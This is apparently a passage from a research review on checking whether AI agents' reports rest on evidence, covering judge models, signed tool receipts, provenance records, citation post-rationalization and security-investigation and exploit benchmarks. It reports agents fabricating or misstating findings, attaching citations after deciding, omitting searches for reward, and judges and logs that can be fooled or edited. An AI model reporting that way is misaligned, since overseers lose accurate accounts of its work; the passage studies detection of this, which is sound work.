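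Incomplete evidence could also mean that the annotators missed a valid route to the answer. To check this, Wang and colleagues read 100 runs from three models that had a correct diagnosis but incomplete evidence. In 73, the agent stopped at a revealing error message without checking the underlying cause. In 22, it guessed from ambiguous evidence, and it found a valid route the annotators had missed in only 5. A correct diagnosis without closure is therefore more often an inference from indirect evidence than a guess. Wang and colleagues still give these runs no credit for closure, because engineers should confirm a cause before trying to repair it.

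How an agent organises its work also affects how much evidence it collects. Wang and colleagues ran the same model, GLM-5.1, with several agent designs. Two of the designs each diagnosed 84% of the shop's faults correctly, but one achieved closure in 68% of cases and the other in 81%.

### What a grounding judge is asked

Wang and colleagues could score evidence automatically because they had listed the relevant tool outputs in advance. Without such a list, evaluators often use a judge model to check whether the agent's claims are grounded in the trajectory.

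Jia, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *What is Your Agent's GPA?* (GPA stands for goal, plan and action), divide the evaluation of a trajectory among several judges with different criteria. Two of the judges are relevant to evidence. The logical consistency judge checks whether each step is supported by the context and reasoning before it, whether the agent followed its instructions, and whether it recovered from errors. The tool calling judge checks whether the agent called tools correctly and interpreted their outputs faithfully.

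Jia and colleagues tested the judges on agent runs in which experts had already marked the errors. In 59 runs with 281 errors of all kinds, the full set of judges caught 95% of the errors and correctly located 86%. A single judge with one general prompt caught 55% and located 49%. These figures don't measure how often the judges objected to a sound step. The judges' ratings agreed with human ratings 73% of the time on this benchmark and 82% of the time on 17 runs of a commercial data agent.

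The wording of the judge's prompt had a large effect. On a set of coding runs, the logical consistency judge caught 50% of the relevant errors with a handwritten prompt and 83% with an automatically optimised one. Evaluators therefore need to retest a judge when they use it on a new kind of agent.

Vohra, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DeReAct*, put three yes-or-no questions to a judge, Claude Opus 4.7:

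- Does the answer follow from information that is actually in the trajectory?
- Did the agent use the sources that the question required?
- Did the agent admit to guessing?

The judge did not see the reference answer, so it could not rate a poorly supported answer as well supported just because it was correct. The questions came from GAIA, a benchmark that requires web search and other tools. When Claude Opus 4.5 worked as a standard agent, 80% of its correct answers followed from the trajectory, compared with 30% of its incorrect ones. It flagged only 5.6% of its correct answers as guesses, so most of the correct answers without full support came with no warning.

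DeReAct is an agent design in which a second model can reject a final answer until the recorded evidence supports it. With Opus 4.5, this raised the share of answers that followed from the trajectory from 61% to 70%. Accuracy rose only from 61.6% to 62.6%, which is within the noise, so a score based on answers alone would not have shown the improvement. All of these grounding figures come from one judge model in the same family as the agent, and Vohra and colleagues do not compare its verdicts with human judgments.

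A judge using either group's questions could also accept restatement and recall. The "context" before a step includes the prompt and whatever the agent has already written, and the trajectory that Vohra and colleagues give their judge includes the agent's reasoning. If an agent recalls a fact early in the run and repeats it in its answer, a judge may accept the answer because the fact is in the trajectory. A judge could accept A2 too, since it follows from the alert. A stricter judge would see the prompt, the observations and the agent's text under separate headings, and would have to quote the observation behind each claim. It would also need a rule like LEGION's that repeating the alert is not a finding.

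Soni used a similar method in ToolFailBench. One of the two judges had to quote the tool calls and the answer before choosing a label, while the other followed a decision tree. On the same runs, the rate of clean tool use was about six percentage points lower with the decision-tree judge. Since the judges were also different models, the prompts may not explain the whole gap.

### Details missing from the reference answer

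A judge that sees the reference answer but not the tool outputs can make the opposite mistake of rejecting supported claims. *NEIGHBOR* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) found a likely case in an agent that answers residents' questions about service charges, repairs and local rules in an East Asian city. The study compared seven configurations, including three plain language models and four agents with access to documents, residents' records or both. A human expert and a judge model each scored 350 answers from 1 to 10.

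The two graders received the same questions, reference answers and candidate answers, and used the same six criteria and weights. But they had different rules for details that the reference answer did not mention. The expert accepted such details if they did not contradict the reference. The judge counted any specific contact, address, clause or amount as fabricated if it was missing from the reference and the question did not imply it.

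The judge's average scores were within 0.42 points of the expert's for the plain models, but 0.99 to 1.95 points lower for the agents with tools. The gap was largest on the criterion for avoiding made-up facts, where the judge scored the tool-using answers 2.29 points lower than the expert did. As a result, the judge preferred the version with documents only, while the expert preferred the full system, with documents and records.

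In one example, a resident asked about a fee regulation, and the reference answer said only that a separate policy set the rates. Three versions of the agent all gave the same rates per square metre. The expert scored each of them 8 for avoiding made-up facts, while the judge gave them 2 or 3 and recorded the rates as fabricated.

The judge had no good grounds for this, but the example doesn't prove that the rates came from a tool either. One of the three versions had no access to the document collection, and all three used the same model, which Yang and colleagues had trained on public service documents. The versions could have agreed because the model had memorized the figures. Neither grader received the tool outputs separately, so neither could tell where the rates came from.

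The rule about missing details probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because the judge also scored the tool-using answers more than a point lower on empathy, which has little to do with fabricated amounts. The problem is easy to overlook because the two graders' average scores put the seven configurations in nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.93, while their scores for individual answers had a correlation of only 0.56. Yang and colleagues recommend giving the judge either the retrieved passages or an explicit rule for details beyond the reference. The passages are the better remedy, since a judge with a lenient rule would also accept plausible inventions.

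Showing a judge the evidence does not help if the judge still defers to the answer key. Zhang and Li's judges did this when they rewarded agents for ignoring a flip.

### What the agent did not write down

Even a perfect judge with the full trajectory could not tell whether the verdict in Report B depended on the logs, because the agent may have reached that verdict before making any queries. This would be true even if the agent wrote the verdict only after the queries, since it could have decided on the verdict before writing it down.

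Specific details are easier to judge than verdicts. An agent could hardly have guessed the address 203.0.113.7, so its appearance in both the log and the report is strong evidence that B2 depended on the log. Soni's unexpected values are useful evidence for the same reason. But the evidence for B2 doesn't extend to B4, because an agent can copy accurate details into a report whose verdict it would have given anyway. The details then make the verdict look better founded than it is.

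An agent may also take a correct step without writing it down, such as comparing two labels or noticing an unusual address. A judge that expects to see every inference will mark the agent down for being brief. Cloud-OpsBench avoids this by scoring the tool outputs the agent received instead of its reasoning, but it can then give credit for evidence the agent overlooked or misread.

A trajectory is better at showing that a verdict did not depend on the logs than that it did. The simplest case is when the agent never queried them. If the agent queried them, found only ordinary sign-ins and still reported a takeover without explaining why, the verdict most likely came from something other than the logs.

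## Can each claim be traced to the tool output it came from?

An evaluator who traces Report B by hand has to work out after the run which log entry each sentence came from. A provenance record captures that link during the run. The runtime, the software that executes the agent's tool calls, stores each call and its output as they happen, and the agent names a source for each claim as it reports.

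With such a record, a program can compare stored texts to check whether the agent obtained the evidence for a claim. Checking whether the evidence supports the claim requires interpreting its meaning, so it still needs a person or a judge model, except in simple cases such as counts and names.

The usual vocabulary for such records comes from PROV, a model for describing where data came from, which the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) published in 2013. PROV has entities, such as documents; activities, which use and produce entities; and agents, which are responsible for activities and may be people or software. For B2, the sentence about a sign-in from a new address, the query is an activity and the log output it produced is an entity. The sentence is another entity, derived from that output.

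Wang and colleagues point out in their survey of evidence tracing that PROV cannot express whether an output supports or contradicts a sentence. If an agent misreads a log, its sentence is still derived from that log. Wang and colleagues add relations for support and contradiction, and they mark whether the runtime logged a link, the agent asserted it, or somebody inferred it later. A runtime can log that an agent received an output, but more detailed logging cannot establish that the output supports the agent's sentence or that the sentence depends on it. They therefore advise builders of auditable agents to spend their budget on reruns and human annotation instead of finer logging.

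### Signed receipts for tool calls

Basu (2026), in *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, describes a system that checks an agent's answer against receipts. If a user asks for emails from Alice, it works like this:

1. The runtime, not the language model, runs the email search.
2. The runtime creates a receipt with an ID, the tool's name, the time, the number of results, and a hash of the input and of the output. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if the text changes.
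3. A small program written for that tool extracts facts such as senders, subjects, prices or dates, and adds them to the receipt.
4. The runtime signs the receipt with a secret key. The model never sees the key, so it cannot produce a valid receipt for a call that did not happen.
5. The model gets the search results and the receipt's ID. It writes its answer, then tags each claim with a type of source and the ID of a receipt.
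6. A checking program looks up each receipt, verifies the signature and compares the claim with the stored facts.

If the model writes "You have five emails from Alice", the comparison is:

| | Claim | Receipt |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | Email search | Email search |
| Sender | Alice | Alice |
| Number of results | 5 | 3 |

The program flags the claim because its count differs from the receipt's, even though the signature is valid and the call is real. It would also flag "There are no emails from Alice", because the receipt's count is not zero. If the model had invented the search, the ID it cited would not match any receipt.

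Basu states that changing the number of results would invalidate the signature, but the signature in the published formula covers only the ID, the tool's name, the two hashes and the time. Someone with access to the stored receipts could change the 3 to a 5, and the signature would still be valid. A checker would have to recount the results in the original output to notice the change. Signing the whole receipt would fix this.

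Basu tested the system on 1,800 constructed responses in English, Hindi, Chinese and Spanish. Of these, 1,200 contained a deliberately inserted error and 600 were clean. The system detected 91% of the errors, raised a false alarm on 4% of the clean responses and added about 12 milliseconds per response. A classifier that looked only at features of the response detected 68%, with 10% false alarms. Detection varied by type of error:

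| Inserted error | Detected |
|---|---|
| A tool call that never happened | 94.2% |
| "Nothing found" when the tool returned results | 91.3% |
| A wrong fact, such as a sender or a price | 89.1% |
| A wrong count | 87.6% |
| An inference presented as a direct finding | 82.3% |
| A web source the agent never opened | 78.4% |

These rates average 87%, which doesn't match the overall figure of 91% even though each type has the same number of cases. It is also unclear why the system missed 6% of the invented calls, since looking up a non-existent ID should always fail.

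When errors are rare, even a 4% false-alarm rate can mean that many alarms are false. If 50 out of 1,000 responses contained an error, the system would raise about 46 correct alarms and 38 false ones. Basu acknowledges that real errors may also be subtler than inserted ones.

Receipts can also expose results that the agent left out. Suppose the agent that wrote Report B had also checked the company calendar, learned that j.marsh was travelling, and never mentioned it. Every sentence in the report could still pass its check, but no sentence would cite the receipt for the calendar query. The system can list uncited receipts, although the test did not include this kind of omission. Most uncited receipts are probably harmless, so somebody has to read them to find the ones that matter.

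### Records that the model writes itself

A receipt for a query that returned 500 log entries doesn't show which entry a sentence relies on. In Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *TRACER*, the model has to be more specific. Its agents answer questions about images with seven tools, including text recognition, web search and a calculator. For every sentence of the answer, the model names the tool call, copies the supporting text from its output, and states how the two are related:

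- **Quotation:** the sentence repeats the output almost word for word.
- **Compression:** the sentence summarises a longer output.
- **Inference:** the sentence follows from one or more outputs by reasoning or calculation.

A record is valid only if the call exists, the copied text really comes from that call, and the text supports the sentence in the stated way. During training, an answer earned a reward only if it was correct and all of its records were valid. The size of the reward depended on how many of the agent's calls it cited:

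R = 1 + 0.5 × (calls cited ÷ calls made)

A correct answer that cites two of its three calls earns 1.33, while the same answer without the unused call earns 1.5. Yu and colleagues compared three ways of training the same model, using 2,550 test questions:

| Training | Correct answers | Tool calls | Answers with only valid records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples of tool use | 70.9% | 4,949 | – |
| Examples with records | 73.6% | 4,034 | 77.5% |
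| Examples with records, then rewards | 78.2% | 3,486 | 93.6% |

In one case, the question was when a motorcycle manufacturer shown in a picture first entered racing. The agent trained on examples with records used an image describer, text recognition and a web search, but its answer cited only the image describer and the web search. The agent trained with rewards skipped text recognition and still answered correctly.

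But fewer calls are not always better. An agent that searches for contrary evidence, finds none and doesn't mention the search gets a lower reward than one that never looked. The calendar query about j.marsh would also count as waste. An agent can also raise its reward by citing a call it didn't need, if the output happens to support the sentence. A judge model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, produced the last column, so that column includes any mistakes the judge made.

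### Sealing the claim and the trajectory together

A genuine citation and a genuine log may not belong together. Someone could copy a sentence from one run into the report of another, or replace the cited document with a later version. *Actions with Receipts* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) guards against this by computing a single hash over a record of the claim's exact position in the answer, the source passage, the document version, and the ordered list of events up to the answer, so a change to any of these can be detected.

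The check caught 1,275 of 1,280 substitutions, such as moving a claim or a piece of evidence from one run to another, and wrongly rejected 0.3% of valid records. It caught 99% of the moved claims with the joined record, compared with 18% with ordinary citations and a separate log.

A second test shows that a record can pass this check even when the passage doesn't support the claim. Hu and colleagues altered 16 valid records in ten ways each. Nine of the alterations damaged the record, for example by changing a quotation or the order of events, and the check rejected all 144 damaged records. The tenth left the record intact but paired the passage with a similarly worded claim that it didn't support, and the check accepted all 16 of these.

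It did so because its simplest rule treats a claim as supported if at least half of its words appear in the passage. For example, a log entry might read "j.marsh signed in from a new address at 09:31", while the agent reports that "j.marsh never signed in from a new address". The rule ignores single letters, which leaves seven words in the claim. Six of them are in the entry, so the rule accepts the opposite of what the log shows. On 384 pairs of claims and passages that people had labelled, this rule accepted 32% of the unsupported claims, while a stricter rule that also compares numbers, names, dates and contradictory terms accepted 7%.

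The hash is also computed only after the agent has answered. It reveals later changes to the trajectory, but not whether the recorder skipped an event or recorded it wrongly during the run.

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) distinguishes a log's integrity from its completeness. Signatures can show that nobody altered the entries, but they cannot reveal an event that nobody recorded. Finding a missing event requires a second log with a different author. In Zhao's constructed example, a company claims that a person approves every external email its agent sends. For one email, the agent's log contains a confirmation from the chat window, which looks like approval. The mail gateway's log shows that the email went out, but the log of the server that issues approvals contains none for it. If the approval server's log is complete, this one email refutes the company's claim.

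The approaches differ in who writes the record and who checks it:

| Approach | Who writes the record | Who checks it | What can slip through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed receipts (Basu) | The runtime writes the receipt, and the model links claims to it | A program | Wrong data from a tool, bad reasoning, misleading paraphrases |
| Sentence records (Yu and colleagues) | The model | A program for the format, a judge model for the rest | Anything the judge misjudges |
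| Sealed records (Hu and colleagues) | The runtime | A program for integrity, a separate rule or judge for support | Events the runtime missed, unsupported claims that the rule or judge accepts |
| Outside logs (Zhao) | Another system, such as a mail gateway | An auditor | Actions that bypass that system |

An evaluator who runs the agent on their own computers can usually trust the runtime. An outside auditor may not be able to, because whoever operates the runtime can also edit its logs. None of the systems that Wang and colleagues compare has any reported protection against such edits.

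### Sources attached after the answer

An agent that reached its verdict before checking the evidence can also produce a flawless record. If the agent that wrote Report B had based its verdict on the alert alone, then queried and cited both logs, its citations would still be genuine and the log entries would still support the verdict.

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) calls it post-rationalization when a model settles on an answer without regard to the documents, then searches them for support. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, measured how easily a citation can be moved to a different passage. They gave a model a question and five passages and required it to cite one passage for each sentence of its answer. They then copied four consecutive words from one of its sentences to the end of a passage it had not cited for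 that sentence, and asked again.

In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. Khan and Bhuyan then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary, even though the article about Ledger was still there.

The citation moved to the altered passage for 9–15% of sentences on three Wikipedia-based question sets, and for 3% on a set based on other web pages. The model's output involved no randomness, so the citation would not have moved without the added words. Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same model by rewarding correct answers. Their rates were similar, and one agent's were slightly higher. The study was large enough to detect a difference of about seven percentage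 points.

These rates show how often a few matching words are enough to make a model cite a passage, not what share of ordinary citations models attach afterwards. The added words can also name the subject of the claim, so the altered passage may look slightly relevant even to a careful reader. A citation that doesn't change may also be a rationalization. The models were small (7 billion parameters) and could not run their own searches.

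The timing of the records is no safeguard either. In Basu's system, the model adds its tags after writing the answer. TRACER's model writes each sentence together with its record, but it learned to do so from examples that another model wrote. That other model received the question, the tool outputs and the correct answer, wrote an explanation leading to that answer, and then found a source for each sentence.

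Yu and colleagues filtered these examples with a kind of withdrawal test. They removed each cited piece of evidence, kept the rest of the trajectory, and had a verifier reassess the answer and its records. If nothing changed, they discarded the example. This and their other filters left 14,183 of 23,655 examples. The test can discard accurate records, because a fact that appears in two outputs is still available when either one is removed. They also applied it only to the examples, not to the answers the trained agent later gave. They acknowledge that a valid record does not prove that the model used the evidence.

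To establish whether a verdict depends on the evidence, an evaluator still has to change the evidence and rerun the agent, as Zhang and Li did. A provenance record makes this easier by identifying which outputs to change. If the evaluator replaces every output the agent cited and the agent gives the same verdict, the verdict did not depend on those outputs.

### Combined evidence and claims of absence

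The verdict in B4 rests on two log entries. Either one could be innocent, since people do sign in from new places and do forward their mail, but together they make a strong case. Basu's program checks that the premises of an inference exist, not that the conclusion follows from them. The sealed records use a rule that accepts a claim c if any single cited passage supports it, and that never joins passages together. For passages e₁ and e₂, the difference is:

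- Separate check: S(c, e₁) or S(c, e₂)
- Joint check: S(c, e₁ and e₂)

Here S means that the evidence is sufficient for the claim. When each entry is checked separately, a strict S rejects B4 despite good evidence, while a lenient S accepts it based on one insufficient entry. A record for an inference should therefore list its premises as a group, and the judge should assess them together. TRACER allows several sources for a sentence, but its examples average only 1.07 sources per sentence, so they offer little practice in combining evidence.

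Claims of absence are harder to trace because there is no entry to cite. Suppose an agent reports that "no other host was affected" by an attack. Basu's program accepts this claim if the cited query returned nothing, but a query about a single host for a single hour can return nothing too. The program could also reject a sound claim if the agent listed the status of all 200 hosts and saw that only one was infected, because that query returned 200 results instead of none. The receipt stores the query only as a hash, so the runtime has to keep the full query for a checker to see which hosts and times it covered.

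Zhao proposes three verdicts for claims about everything an agent did, and they also suit the claim about hosts. That claim is contradicted if the records show even one other affected host. It is supported only if the records cover every host for the whole period and show no signs of the attack on any of them. Otherwise it is undecidable, and the auditor names the missing record. If 20 of the 200 hosts send no logs, for example, the agent can report that it found no signs of the attack on the other 180.

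### Labelling the prompt as a source

Neither Basu's tags nor TRACER's records can mark a claim as coming from the prompt. In TRACER, every sentence must cite a tool call. Since B1, the arrival of the email at 09:14, comes from the alert, the agent would have to leave it out or find a tool output that seems to contain the same information. Basu's system would label B1 "ungrounded", as it would a guess.

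Wang and colleagues treat the user's request and the system's instructions as possible sources, alongside documents and tool outputs. The runtime has the prompt before the first tool call, so it could easily store it as a source with its own ID. The two invented reports would then look like this:

| Source | Report A | Report B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | A1, A2 | B1 |
| Tool output | – | B2, B3 |
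| Inference from tool outputs | – | B4 |
| No valid source | A3, A4, A5 | B5 |

Readers could see at once that nothing in Report A came from an investigation. But if the agent assigns the labels, it may cite a mail log for A2, which only rewords the alert's "suspicious". An evaluator can catch this by checking each claim against the prompt alone as well as against the output it cites:

| | Cited output supports the claim | Cited output does not support it |
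|---|---|---|
| **Prompt alone supports it** | Confirmation, or an echo of the prompt | Restatement |
| **Prompt alone does not support it** | New finding | Unsupported claim |

To tell whether a tool's output confirms a claim in the prompt or only repeats it, the evaluator needs to know where the tool's input came from. An ordinary log may show that an agent read a web page and then sent an email, but as Wang and colleagues note, it may not show whether the recipient's address came from the page, the user or the model. Agent-Sentry, one of the systems they review, tracks the origin of such values to stop malicious pages from controlling an agent. The same information would show when an agent had copied the alert's words into a tool that then returned them.

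Some claims need more than one label. For example, the 17-minute gap between the email and the sign-in is calculated from a time in the prompt and a time in the log. The record should cite both, because the agent found only the second.

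## Do security agents find more than the alert already says?

A security investigation usually starts from text that already contains part of the answer. An alert names a user, device or address and gives the reason a detector flagged it. An advisory, a public notice of a software flaw, names the product and describes the problem. A language model can turn either into a page of fluent prose with a severity rating and recommendations, as in Report A, and a busy reader may not notice that nothing in it is new. Designers of security benchmarks have responded by putting less into the prompt, giving credit only for evidence from the logs, and measuring how much the prompt itself contributes.

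### Thin alerts in a simulated company

In LEGION, Amouyal and colleagues made the alert as uninformative as they could. Their simulator generates a company's logs of sign-ins, emails, files, programs and network traffic. The main simulated company, a healthcare firm called Meridian, has more than 300 employees and about 600,000 logged events. A second company, NexusTech, has more than 2 million events. The simulator also adds harmless events that look like attacks, such as sign-ins by employees who are travelling or working late at night.

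A security expert wrote 74 attack scenarios, of which 4 last minutes, 44 last hours and 26 last several days. For each run, the simulator picks a new victim, new attacker addresses and new times, so an agent can't remember these details from training, although it may know how such attacks usually unfold.

The agent starts with only an alert. The published example shows an employee's email address, a time, the name of the product that raised the alert, and that a message matched some detection rules. It does not identify the sender or include any of the message. An agent that only reworded the alert could report that a suspicious email had arrived, but not who sent it or what happened next.

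Amouyal and colleagues measure two kinds of recall:

- **Event recall** is the share of the attack's logged events that came up during the investigation. It scores the trajectory.
- **Findings recall** is the share of the expected conclusions that a judge, GPT-4o mini, finds in the agent's report.

Under the judge's instructions, a finding counts only if the report gives specific details, such as addresses, times or tool results. Repeating the alert or ticket doesn't count, and neither does speculation that no query supports.

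In LEGION, the judge receives only the report and the list of expected findings, so it can't compare the report with the alert. If an agent copied the victim's address and the exact time from the alert, the judge could mistake those details for results. It could also accept an invented query result, because it never sees the trajectory. The main protection against restatement is therefore that the alert contains so little to copy. Giving the judge the alert as well would be an easy improvement.

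To validate the judge, Amouyal and colleagues inspected 100 of its judgments and agreed with 98. Most expected findings were present in the reports, so a random sample of 100 would include fewer than ten rejections and perhaps no restated alerts. The 98% agreement is therefore good evidence that the judge recognises findings that are present, but much weaker evidence that it enforces the rule against repeating the alert.

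### Two recalls that don't match item by item

The main experiment used GPT-5.5 in five agent designs. The averages by length of attack, in percent, are:

| Attack lasts | Event recall, Meridian / NexusTech | Findings recall, Meridian / NexusTech | Reported indicators that were correct, Meridian / NexusTech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes | 97 / 95 | 100 / 100 | 56 / 59 |
| Hours | 97 / 97 | 97 / 96 | 70 / 72 |
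| Days | 82 / 86 | 86 / 91 | 60 / 68 |

(Indicators are the internet addresses, domains, links and email addresses that the report attributes to the attack.)

These agents found far more than the alert contained. Their larger problem was that about a third of the indicators they reported were unrelated to the attack.

The agents did worst when the attack was slow. In a fraud spread over weeks of ordinary-looking email, findings recall ranged from 38% to 75% across agents. They noticed the first suspicious event but didn't trace what followed, so their reports added least to the alert in these cases.

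Some of the tools do part of the investigation, for example by listing risky users, so an agent could just repeat their results. Amouyal and colleagues therefore reran two of the agent designs with only database queries and a basic lookup of known malicious addresses. For one design, findings recall fell only from 92% to 89%, and event recall from 91% to 84%.

They also tried four other models on Meridian, with one victim per scenario:

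| Model | Event recall, single agent | Findings recall, single agent | Event recall, team of agents | Findings recall, team of agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 83 | 89 | 75 | 85 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 88 | 91 | 81 | 85 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78 | 82 | 64 | 37 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 75 | 89 | 71 | 91 |

Claude Opus 4.7 reported 89% of the findings after seeing 75% of the events. It is tempting to conclude that 14% of the findings came from somewhere other than the logs, but the two percentages count different things. Suppose an attack leaves 12 events, three behind each of four expected findings:

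- One agent sees nine events, including at least one for every finding, and reports all four. Its event recall is 75% and its findings recall is 100%, yet it has evidence for everything it reports.
- Another agent sees all nine events behind the first three findings. It reports two of those, forgets the third and correctly guesses the fourth. Both recalls are 75%, but one finding has no evidence behind it.

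Guessing and a gap can therefore each occur without the other. The instructions also widen the gap by telling the judge to accept any specific evidence for a broadly worded finding. A gap in the other direction, like that of Gemini's team of agents, suggests that evidence was lost between the investigation and the report. To identify unsupported findings, an evaluator would have to list the events sufficient to support each finding, as Cloud-OpsBench's annotators did for faults in cloud software.

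All five authors work at Legion Security, a vendor with a commercial interest in how people judge such agents. But they write that this level of precision would make autonomous use difficult, and they have released the simulator and scenarios for others to check.

### Alerts as unverified leads

In *APTInvestBench*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) matched evidence to conclusions item by item. They built 56 simulated intrusions from published reports of real ones and hid them in 16.4 million log records. Fewer than one record in a thousand belongs to an attack.

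The agent receives three alerts, one from the intrusion and two from harmless activity, and isn't told which is which. Before interpreting an alert, it has to run a prescribed query for the records behind it. Its report must cite log records for every action it attributes to the attacker, and it can cite only records that its queries returned. The alert is not a log record, so the agent can't cite it. An agent that recognised the historical intrusion would still need to find the simulated records.

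For each attacker action, the researchers listed every combination of records they accept as sufficient evidence. About 70% of the actions need at least two records. For example, one record may show that a process created a file, while another identifies the program that process was running.

Wang and colleagues look for a combination of records sufficient to support each action, first among all the available records, then among those the agent's queries returned, and finally among those its report cites. Across eleven models, the agents obtained sufficient evidence for an average of 44.3% of the actions that the logs could support, but their reports cited sufficient evidence for only 25.0%. Almost half of the actions for which the agents had obtained sufficient evidence therefore lacked the citations a reader would need to check them.

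The baseline here is the prescribed queries alone, which returned sufficient evidence for 16.4% of the actions when logs were complete. After investigating further, an agent running MiniMax-M3 had sufficient evidence for 59.0%, and one running GPT-6 Astra had it for 80.3%. Astra's 64-point gain is easier to interpret than an ordinary evidence gain because an agent keeps the results of the prescribed queries it has run, so losses on some actions can't offset gains on others.

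The researchers also varied which logs were available. When they removed the network logs, average citation coverage fell by only 1.6 points, but 35.5% of the actions that reports had previously supported lost their support, while other actions gained it. Much of this may be ordinary variation. In a control condition that removed only harmless records, similar to Zhang and Li's null edit, 21 of 81 supported actions (26%) lost their support, by the paper's counts. The two comparisons cover somewhat different cases, and neither includes repeated runs on identical logs.

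The test checks record identifiers, so it can show that an agent obtained and cited the right evidence, but not that the agent understood it. A report could cite the correct records and still describe them wrongly.

### When the alert is the only signal

Sometimes the alert alone is enough. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) studies triage, the first decision about whether to close an alert or pass it to a human analyst. A SOC, or security operations centre, is the team that handles a company's alerts. The researchers replayed four days of recorded logs and gave agents 1,247 alerts one at a time, with tools to search the surrounding activity. Attacks had caused 225 of the alerts.

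They compared five common ways of organising an agent, all with the model GPT-4.1. Every one wrongly closed at least 40.4% of the attack alerts. Searches that returned nothing were a large part of the problem:

| Agent design | Attacks closed when some search returned records | Attacks closed when no search did |
|---|---|---|
| Single pass | 27.6% | 80.0% |
| Step-by-step search | 30.3% | 98.6% |
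| Search, then self-review | 37.6% | 96.2% |

The agents treated an empty search result as evidence that the alert was harmless, usually without having searched widely enough to justify this. When agents reviewed their own work, they made more verdicts wrong than right. The self-review design changed 95 verdicts, 79 from correct to wrong and 16 from wrong to correct, and made 74 of these changes without retrieving any new record.

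Tsegai and colleagues then built a system called AIDA, in which separate agents investigate, challenge and judge each case. In its instructions, they warn that for some events, such as a stranger scanning a website, the alert often contains the only signal, so finding nothing else is no reason to close the alert. AIDA missed only 3.1% of the attacks.

An agent can rely on the alert in this way without restating it. An alert can contain a raw observation, such as the text of a web request, as well as the detector's opinion that the request is suspicious. An agent derives something from the prompt if it examines the request and explains why it looks like an attack, but not if it only repeats that the request is suspicious. LEGION's alerts leave out the raw observation, so its agents cannot analyze the alert in this way.

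In this sample, however, the alert alone was enough to identify almost every attack. Two detection rules produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones. Escalating every alert from those two rules and closing the rest, without searching, would catch 220 attacks with no false alarms. AIDA caught 218 with 12 false alarms. This policy isn't a fair competitor, because nobody could have known it without seeing the labels, but neither was the classifier that Gururangan and colleagues trained on half of each language example. Like that classifier, it shows that a good score on this sample doesn't require gathering evidence. It also means that the typical mistake of the first five designs was to abandon a good signal in the alert because a search came back empty, not to rely too heavily on the alert.

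Much of AIDA's improvement may come from its instructions. On a subset of 300 alerts, its investigating agent alone had an F1 score of 0.917, compared with 0.952 for the full system. F1 combines the share of attacks caught with the share of escalations that were correct. The five original designs scored between 0.371 and 0.744 on the full sample. No experiment removed only the advice about trusting the alert.

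AIDA also did well on a second set of recorded logs, with an F1 of 0.927, and missed one attack out of 20. In that case, the agent searched for a web address that appeared only once in the logs, and the search returned only the original alert. All three agents agreed to close the case, but the search result repeated what was already in the prompt, and more reviewers could not have drawn new evidence from it.

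### The same task with and without a description

In some evaluations, agents try to find or exploit software flaws instead of investigating alerts. When researchers run the same task with and without a description of the flaw, the difference in scores measures how much the description contributes.

*CVE-Bench* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2025) contains 40 such tasks, built from critical flaws in web applications. The flaws come from the CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) list, a public catalogue that gives each known flaw an identifier. The agent gets a high-level description of the flaw in the "one-day" condition, but only the goal in the "zero-day" condition, where it has to find the flaw itself. A program checks whether the attack worked, so the agent gets no credit for restating the description and can use it only to decide where to look.

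In the original experiments, the best agent succeeded on up to 13% of the tasks when given a description of the flaw. According to a talk about *CVE-Bench*, the success rate without a description was about 10%, a difference of roughly one task out of 40. These agents were so weak that knowing about the flaw hardly helped them.

Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CyberEvolver*, ran four newer open models on an updated version. They measured a simple agent's success in one attempt and in at least one of 16 attempts. They also tested their own system, which rewrites its instructions and tools after each failure and gets at most 16 attempts. Each cell gives the success rate without and then with the description, in percent:

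| Model | One attempt | 16 attempts | Up to 16 attempts, revising after failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 13.0 / 16.9 | 15.0 / 27.5 | 25.0 / 32.5 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 18.3 / 26.1 | 20.0 / 37.5 | 37.5 / 45.0 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 13.4 / 15.8 | 17.5 / 30.0 | 27.5 / 40.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 14.7 / 16.8 | 15.0 / 27.5 | 32.5 / 32.5 |

In a single attempt, the description of the flaw added 2 to 8 percentage points. Over 16 attempts, it added 12.5 to 17.5 points, because agents without it gained little from trying again. Agents that revised their approach gained more from repeated attempts, and for them the description added 0 to 12.5 points. The description therefore helps less when an agent can find the flaw without it. Each of the 40 tasks counts for 2.5 points, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

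A prompt can also reveal where a flaw is without describing it. *HoF-Bench* (2026) describes a small earlier test in which cheap models recovered much of the published analysis of several well-known flaws after someone had isolated the relevant code for them. In a real search, finding that code may take most of the effort.

### Identifiers, memory and unpublished flaws

Leaving the description out of the prompt does not remove it from the model's training data. *Using LLMs for Security Advisory Investigations* (Abdullah, Nugroho and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which the prompt contained almost nothing to restate. The researchers gave ChatGPT bare CVE identifiers, which consist of a year and a serial number, and asked for the title, affected product, severity and description. Half of the 200 identifiers were real, and half were invented.

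One evaluator rated the resulting advisories plausible for 96% of the real identifiers and 97% of the invented ones, so plausibility was useless as a sign of whether a flaw existed. The advisories were almost entirely fabricated. For the real identifiers, 95% of the descriptions were totally different from the originals, and none were even "quite similar".

This may understate the model's knowledge. When Abdullah and colleagues gave it the text of real advisories, it named the right identifier for 94 out of 100. It apparently could produce an identifier from a description but not a description from an identifier. The prompt also told it to return only the requested fields, which left little room for a response like "I don't know." The tests ran from April to June 2024, so the rates are probably out of date.

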